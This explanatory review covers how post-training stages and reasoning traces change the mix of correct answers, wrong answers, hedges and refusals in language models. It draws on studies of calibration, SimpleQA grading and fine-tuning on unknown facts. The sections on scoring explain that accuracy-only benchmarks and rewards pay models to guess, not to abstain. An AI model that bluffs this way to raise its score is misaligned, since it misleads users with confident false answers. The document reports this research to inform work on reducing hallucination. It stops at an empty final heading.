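# How Instruction Tuning and Reasoning Traces Change the Mix of Correct Answers, Hedges and Refusals

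## Kinds of response and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers train their models to hallucinate less, but this training also changes how often a model answers, qualifies its answer or declines to answer. A count of false statements therefore means little without a count of the model's other responses.

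One question in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, is whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The reference answer is Akiko Kumahira. The table gives an invented example of each of five kinds of reply, with the grade it would get under SimpleQA's rules.

| Kind of response | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Akiko Kumahira." | Correct |
| Wrong answer | "Keiko Tanaka." | Incorrect |
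| Hedge | "I think it was Akiko Kumahira, but I am not sure." | Correct (incorrect if the name is wrong) |
| Abstention | "I don't know whom he married." | Not attempted |
| Safety refusal | "I can't share personal details about private individuals." | Not attempted |

Abstentions and safety refusals both leave the user without an answer, but for different reasons. A model abstains because it lacks the fact or the question has no answer, whereas it refuses on safety grounds because a rule about harm or privacy forbids the reply, even though it may be able to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses "refusal" in its passages on safety policy and "abstention" in its passage on factual questions. Many papers use "refusal" for both, and some graders count them together. *Cortex* (2026) uses a single label for replies that admit ignorance, refuse, or are too vague to make a claim. Under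 such a label, a model that has only become stricter about privacy looks the same as one that has become better at admitting ignorance.

### The training stages

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models, whose base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its first stage. Everything after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to example requests. The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate scoring model to those judgements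 and then train against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, learns from the pairs without a scoring model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tülu 3* (2024) named. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, determines the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the last two stages by what evaluates the replies, which is a learned judge in preference tuning and a program in RLVR. Developers can also skip stages, and *Olmo 3* includes a variant trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

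A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a problem before its final answer. Olmo 3 Think writes one and Olmo 3 Instruct does not, although both come from the same base model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes a trace, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

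Whether these stages favour an honest "I don't know" depends on what the example replies contain, what the judges prefer and how the automatic check scores a non-answer.

### SimpleQA and its grader

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One human annotator wrote each question and linked to a page supporting the answer. A second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. To make the benchmark difficult, the writers tried each question on four OpenAI models, for most of the project all versions of GPT-4, and could keep it only if at least one model got it wrong. SimpleQA scores therefore show how well a model handles difficult facts, and its error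 rate on everyday questions may be far lower.

To check the data, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, reviewed the mismatches by hand and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticized the dataset for incorrect labels, redundant questions and an unbalanced choice of topics, and published a filtered set of 1,000 questions.

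A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies with each grade and disagreed with the model's grade on two of the 300.

Hedges do not receive a separate grade. The grader is instructed to disregard the hedge and grade the content. The instructions use the example of naming Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. A reply that gives both names but expresses uncertainty is graded correct. A reply is graded incorrect if it suggests a child called James and advises the user to check, or if it offers several pairs of names, even when one pair is right.

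The grading is odder for replies that show partial knowledge. The reply "Malia" counts as incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits doubt about her sister counts as not attempted. When the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted. A change in wording can therefore keep some replies from being counted as incorrect, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

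Other graders also ignore hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to ignore linguistic cues and to count even a random guess as an attempt. Kalai and colleagues concede that the three grades form a "false trichotomy", since they don't reflect the size of an error or the degree of doubt, but prefer them to a split into right and wrong, which has no category for "I don't know".

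The tester's instructions also matter. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI gives the prompt it puts after each question, which describes the exercise as a guessing game, promises no penalty for a wrong answer and asks for a single best guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, instead tells the model to answer only if confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. The same model could attempt nearly every question under the first prompt and far fewer under the second.

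### Six measures from three counts

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of questions not attempted. The total number of questions is then N = C + W + A. Under SimpleQA's rules, a hedge that names an answer counts toward C or W, and a safety refusal counts toward A, as abstentions do.

OpenAI tested two of its small reasoning models from 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor, o4-mini, on SimpleQA without web access. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly and abstained on 52, while o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly and abstained on 1. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports the correct and wrong shares. The abstentions are from *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI web article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues.

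| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 22% | 24% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 48% | 99% |
| Wrong share of all responses | W / N | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | W / (C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score, in points | 100 × (C − W) / N | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but behind on the wrong shares and the net score, by very different margins. An answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini has a 54% chance of being false (26 out of 48), a modest improvement on 76% for o4-mini (75 out of 99). The wrong share of non-correct responses is how often a model gave a false answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it failed to get right. It is a third for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78) and 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76).

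Any of the three wrong shares can be called a "hallucination rate", and a change in coverage distorts each one differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the wrong share of all responses, defining the rate as whether the model answered the question incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues use the wrong share of non-correct responses, in which they include a fourth grade, "partially correct". Wei and colleagues report "correct given attempted", which is 100% minus the wrong share of attempted answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* includes another rate for longer replies, the percentage of individual factual claims that contain an error.

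Coverage also varies with the questions. In the gpt-oss card, o4-mini answers 35.6% of PersonQA, a set of questions about people, correctly and 36.1% wrongly. About 28% of the questions therefore have no graded answer, compared with under 2% on SimpleQA in the same card. The published figures do not show how much of that 28% is due to ignorance and how much to privacy refusals.

A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0, higher than both of OpenAI's models. Jackson and colleagues, who use the net score as their headline index, point out that such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. All 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions, however.

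### Risk and coverage

Each of these numbers describes a model at one level of willingness to answer, while a risk-coverage curve describes it at all levels. To draw one, a tester attaches a confidence score to every answer, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and computes the share that are wrong (the risk) among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to all of them (full coverage). If more confident answers are more likely to be right, the risk falls as coverage shrinks. The curve is flat when confidence is unrelated to correctness, because withholding the least confident answers then removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion.

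OpenAI's figures give one point per model, with 54% risk at 48% coverage for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% risk at 99% coverage for o4-mini. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48 questions in 100, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini did better at that coverage, with 22 right and 26 wrong. Either it knows more than o4-mini, or it abstains mainly where it would have been wrong. One point per model is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a full risk-coverage curve for each would help considerably.

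Kalai and colleagues propose a similar test that needs no confidence scores. The tester states in the prompt how confident the model must be before it answers, varies that threshold, and compares accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

### When guessing pays

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the scoring. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

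p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, that is, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 1, the penalty in the net score, the bar is 50%. With L = 3 it is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%, a level of reliability that none of the models tested by Wei and colleagues in 2024 reached on the questions they attempted. Kalai and colleagues write the same rule the other way round: to set a bar of t, charge t/(1 − t) for a mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 beside t = 0.75, where their formula gives 3.)

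When L = 0, the bar is zero, and any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's article gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of such questions the guesser scores higher. Plain accuracy, the usual score, has L = 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and only one can give any credit for abstaining. A training reward with no penalty for wrong answers creates the same incentive to guess.

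OpenAI's o4-mini answered 51 more questions per 100 than gpt-5-thinking-mini, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Under the rule, with a penalty of L for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. These scores are equal at L = 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one.

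Some scores imply a confidence threshold for guessing without stating it. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct-given-attempted, which works out as 2C / (2C + 2W + A). They warn that it rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right. The threshold is actually lower, because a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the F-score the model would get by abstaining. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose F-score is about 30%, any chance above about 15% is enough. This low threshold can change a ranking. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4 against 35.0), but Claude, which left 35% of the questions unattempted, had the higher net score (−7.2 against −22.6).

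No value of L is right for every use, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on who relies on it. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary but argue for stating it in the question, because a model given no information about the penalty has no basis for deciding when to stop guessing. Even with that information, a model that estimates p poorly will apply the rule poorly. If only 60% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct, it will give those answers when the threshold is 75% and lose points on them overall.

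## How post-training and reasoning affect calibration

Base models have a fairly good internal estimate of their chance of being right, although nobody trains them to have it, and they still give many wrong answers. Next-word training explains both the estimate and the errors. Post-training and reasoning can then make the estimate less accurate, for different reasons.

### Wrong answers from error-free text

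A base model will repeat some of the mistakes in its training text, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that it will usually make mistakes even if that text contains none.

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a test made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of false statements chosen at random, and ask for a classifier that tells them apart. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The classifier accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

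model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them.

The classifier accepts a false statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which means the model will sometimes write it. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier rejects a valid statement from the training text when the model gives it too little probability to pass the same threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does. The valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest falls on false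 ones.

Birthdays are hard for any classifier because nothing about a name indicates a date. For a person whom the training text never mentions, the classifier can do no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such people come up using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two private individuals' once each. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should concern someone new. With a realistic amount of text, a 20% share of one-off facts implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

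The model may have perfectly memorized the facts that appeared once, so its errors need not involve them. The number of these facts only indicates how many others are missing.

The full bound has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the second and third terms each take off about half a percentage point, leaving 19% minus δ. If N is only a million, the third term alone takes off 12 points.

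The lower bound on the error rate could not be much higher. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly s. The model memorizes every answer in its training text. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random.

All this assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that "I don't know" always counts as valid. It also assumes that the training text consists of questions and replies like those in the test. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but expect even more errors where it fails. The bound is uninformative about the capitals of countries, which training text mentions many times. It also doesn't explain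 why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. It never makes an error, but its miscalibration, δ, is close to 1. Next-word training works against such a model. If the probability of every statement above the threshold is multiplied by a factor, and all probabilities are rescaled to total 1, the training loss changes at a rate equal in size to δ as the factor moves away from 1. When δ is not zero, a small adjustment would therefore lower the loss, and training should find it.

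### Confidence from repeated answers

δ compares totals at a single threshold, so it reveals little about how sure a model is of a particular answer. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can read the probability the model gives to each letter. An open question is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. The largest group gives the model's answer, and that group's share of the replies is the model's semantic confidence. For example, if the question is what year a bridge opened, and 35 replies mean 1912, 10 mean 1913 and 5 mean 1921, the model's answer is 1912 and its semantic confidence is 35/50, or 70%. The model is calibrated at that level if about 70% of the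 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Next-word training should bring this about. Imagine that only 60% of the answers at 70% confidence were right. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true text, and the part of it that depends on the leading answer would average

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on all these questions and shared the difference among its other answers in proportion, that part would fall to

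−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture, because they assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn and prove only weaker versions of the steps from that assumption to calibration.

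How easily the model can make this adjustment depends on what it can predict about its own replies. It writes one token at a time, so to make 1912 less likely as a final answer, it must start changing probabilities at the first token. To do that, it must first estimate how often its replies would give each possible answer. The estimate does not need to identify the correct answer.

The argument applies to instruction tuning as well, because supervised training uses the same loss. It does not apply to preference tuning or RLVR, which train for something else. Suppose the best available evidence gives 1912 a 60% chance of being right and 1913 a 40% chance, and training pays 1 point for a right answer. A model that answers 1912 in a share q of its attempts has an expected reward of

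0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. Training that fully maximized this reward would produce a model that always answers 1912, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. The next-word loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Real training stops short of the maximum, and Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they have no reason to expect calibration after it, not that calibration is impossible.

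The argument fails at a different step when a model reasons before answering. Before a long calculation, even a base model usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone, so it cannot make the adjustment from the first token.

### What post-training does

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct-2) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They included five worked examples in each prompt and had the models reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, a reasoning trace. A second language model extracted the answers from most of the full-sentence replies and, on the two factual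 sets, also grouped answers with the same meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, even on SimpleQA. Model size made little difference, and it did not matter whether the model replied in a word or a sentence. A calibrated model that gets few SimpleQA questions right must spread its 50 replies over many different answers, so asking the same question repeatedly reveals its uncertainty.

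Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. To see which stage caused this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with the same tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about the stages, but it comes from a single family of small models. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is misleading if the term means supervised training alone.

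*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also compares training methods, applying supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO to the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with identical data. Supervised training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which narrowed the gap without correcting the model's confidence. The model had already been through reinforcement learning before these experiments, so supervised training seems able to repair some of the resulting damage to calibration. However, the training data included exercises in which the model evaluated its own answers, so ordinary instruction tuning may not have the same effect.

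Researchers had noticed the loss of calibration years earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.007. After post-training, the gap is 0.074. The plots don't distinguish the effect of supervised training from that of RLHF. They also cover only the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues studied answers that the models wrote themselves.

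*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU to test whether the chat format causes the miscalibration. Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and base models do not. The study tested six post-trained models with and without the template and compared them with their base versions. It uses "instruction tuning" to mean all of the post-training. The last three columns of the table give the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all the answer options.

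| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | Gap, base | Gap, post-trained without template | Gap, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
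| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. It added 0.13 to the calibration gap on average, and the template added another 0.03. The effect of post-training ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B without the template, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

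*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers selecting models for accuracy and seldom checking calibration, so that a training run that improves accuracy but harms calibration looks like a success. This explanation is plausible and fits the table, but the paper bases it on earlier studies of calibration, not on a comparison of developers' practices.

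### What reasoning does

On mathematics problems, the base models that were calibrated when they answered at once became underconfident when they reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues found this on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead. For example, if a model works through a grade-school problem 50 times, reaching the right answer 30 times and various wrong answers the other 20, its semantic confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem, the model's accuracy is close to 100%, about 40 points above its confidence.

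Reasoning lets such a model reach answers it could not have given immediately, so it cannot predict them. Its confidence no longer matches its accuracy, but it is not worse at mathematics, since the most common of its 50 answers to a question is usually correct.

Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition-level problems. On the competition-level problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of at most 0.031 when it answered directly and 0.203 when it reasoned. The post-trained version's error ranged from 0.126 to 0.947 across the three styles of reply.

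Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own 50 answers would be distributed. Where the prediction was accurate, the model was well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor for replies with reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence replies. The test has only 15 data points, from five models and three reply styles, all within one model family and one dataset, but it supports the explanation better than the finding that reasoning harms calibration does on its own.

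The study did not test reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA. The underconfidence seen in mathematics may not carry over to factual questions, because a calculation has intermediate steps that can each go wrong, while recalling a name may have none.

### Calibrated models can still guess

A model can be well calibrated across repeated answers and still never say "I don't know". Suppose a calibrated model has 90% confidence on 50 questions and 10% confidence on another 50. If it always gives its most common answer, it will get 45 of the first group and 5 of the second right, for a total of 50 right and 50 wrong. If it abstained on the second group, it would get 45 right and only 5 wrong. Its knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases, but only in the second does its uncertainty affect its replies, which next-word training does not specifically encourage. A user who asks only once will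 see a name or a date, with no sign that another attempt would have produced a different one.

A model can therefore have a low calibration error however many answers it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases, both of models that always report 0% confidence. A model that is always wrong has no calibration error, while one that is always right has the largest possible error.

Abstentions can also distort the measurement of calibration. If a model replied "I don't know" all 50 times, those replies would form one group. The model would then have 100% semantic confidence in a reply that doesn't match the reference answer, so it would look extremely overconfident. The worked examples in Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts all give answers, which should make abstentions less common, but abstentions could still account for some of the overconfidence they measured in post-trained models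 on SimpleQA.

Miscalibration as measured by δ can be desirable. Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean that a model which abstains whenever it lacks a fact will output "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, so its δ will be large. The answers it does give can still be right as often as its confidence in them suggests.

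## How instruction and preference tuning change what a model says when it does not know

Instruction tuning is usually the first stage at which developers choose what a model should write when it lacks a fact. Whoever writes the example replies may include facts that the model lacks. If it is trained on a question about where a small town is, paired with the correct county, the model may eventually memorize the county. It also learns to answer such questions with a place name, whether or not it has the fact.

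### What a model learns from questions it cannot answer

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) explains why this habit carries over to new questions. A model that lacks a fact cannot predict the target reply to that question, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions generally look like. Suppose the target reply is "I don't know" for a share r of those questions and a name or date for the rest. As with competing answers to a single question, the next-word loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so the model learns to abstain on unfamiliar questions with probability r. If none of the target replies is an abstention, it learns never to abstain.

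Kang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of the trivia set TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by having the base model answer it 12 times and counting the wrong answers. When every training example had the true answer as its target, the tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their target, it abstained more instead. For the third version, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to questions at random. That model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so which questions have "I don't know" as their target matters more than how many do.

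A multiple-choice version, based on MMLU, used unfamiliar training questions whose correct answers were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the tuned model's probabilities moved towards the same even split, even when the right answer was A or D.

### New facts can damage old ones

Examples that contain unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and simple questions about people, places and works. They first put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples. From each prompt they took the model's top choice and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a question as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of questions)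 and as highly known if the top choice was right under all ten prompts (24%). The rest fell in between.

Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown questions, always using the true answer as the target. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it could reproduce every training answer but did worse on the test set. For a model tuned only on unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On the test questions that the base model had known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

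A simple equation fits the results across all the mixtures:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning unknown examples did about as much harm as learning known examples did good. The coefficient of U was also negative, at −3.0, on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge.

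Later work suggests that much of the damage from fine-tuning on new facts comes from the model forgetting facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

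They then invented up to a million facts that assigned places to countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Tuning on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but tuning on codes lowered it by no more than 4, however many facts were used. Both kinds should have done similar harm if tuning on unknown facts mainly taught a habit of guessing. Names that were part code and part real caused intermediate losses, which were larger when the names more closely resembled real cities in the base model's internal representations.

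Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table in which similar names share storage. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the model's answer about Milan by approximately

change in Milan's score for Greece = learning rate × strength of the push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

A random code produces the same push, but its overlap with Milan is small. The equation is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

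The forgetting tests used only held-out questions that the base model could answer, so unlike Kang and colleagues' study, they don't measure whether a model guesses when it never learned the fact. The same training run can turn some correct answers into wrong ones and some potential abstentions into guesses.

The forgetting is also smaller in ordinary instruction tuning than in experiments designed to produce it. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2.5 points below the base model's and 7.4 points below the peak across their runs. Updating only the attention layers reduced the 7.4-point drop to 0.9 points, but judges liked the replies somewhat less. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version's output probabilities reduced the drop to 1.7 points without making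 judges like the replies less.

### Writing examples around what the model knows

One way to reduce guessing is to find out what the model knows before writing the replies it is trained on. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown questions, replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". They reported the share of questions the model attempted and its accuracy on those, which together give the proportions of correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" replies.

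| Target for unknown questions | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At the best stopping point, training on the new targets removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 7 correct ones. The abstaining model is therefore less accurate, but it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Longer training also harmed it less, since it no longer had to memorize unfamiliar facts.

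Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed a cheaper procedure:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. The developer compares its answers with the reference answers and splits the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Each example keeps its true answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure. The target reply to that question is "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
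4. The developer tunes the model on these examples for one pass, using the ordinary next-word loss on the answers and the statements of certainty.
5. In use, the model answers a question and then completes the sentence "I am …".

Zhang and colleagues call an answer followed by "I am unsure" a refusal, but it is a hedge. It becomes an abstention only if the developer withholds the unsure answers. The method still trains the model on unfamiliar facts, although a single pass should limit the damage because Gekhman and colleagues' model learned such facts slowly. A variant replaces the true answer with an expression of uncertainty, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

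Zhang and colleagues evaluated R-Tuning by ranking each model's answers by confidence and calculating average precision, which is 100 when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. On MMLU subjects that appeared in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary tuning. On other MMLU subjects, it scored 77.4 and 67.4. R-Tuning made little difference for a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored about 25 on MMLU under either method. On unfamiliar topics in another dataset, LLaMA-7B did better with ordinary tuning (78.1 against 74.6).

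A weakness of the procedure is that it asks each question only once, so the label of a half-known fact depends on chance. A version that asks each question ten times, and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, generally ranked answers better, though not for LLaMA-13B on MMLU. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, tuning on half-known facts, which the model got right under some prompts but not others, produced better overall accuracy than tuning on facts it always got right.

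Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on questions with no valid answer, such as those with a false premise. R-Tuning models declined more than 87% of these in every test. Ordinary tuning made the 3-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models decline less often than their base models on all three sets of such questions, but made LLaMA-7B decline more often. On one set, the share declined fell from 24% to 6% for the 13-billion-parameter model and rose from 9% to 18% for LLaMA-7B. A model that declined every question would score 100% on these tests, so the results have to be read alongside those on answerable questions.

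*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar check that Meta used in training Llama 3. The model generates a factual question about a passage from the pretraining data and answers it several times without access to the passage. It then compares the answers with the passage and rates how informative they are. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, the model generates an abstention, which becomes the target reply to that question.

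The questions come from the model's own training text, so the procedure finds facts that the model has read but not retained. It selects answers that are both informative and wrong, because these are the cases where the model would otherwise mislead someone with specific false details. Meta said that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and cited findings by Gekhman and colleagues in support.

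### Why preference tuning discourages hedges

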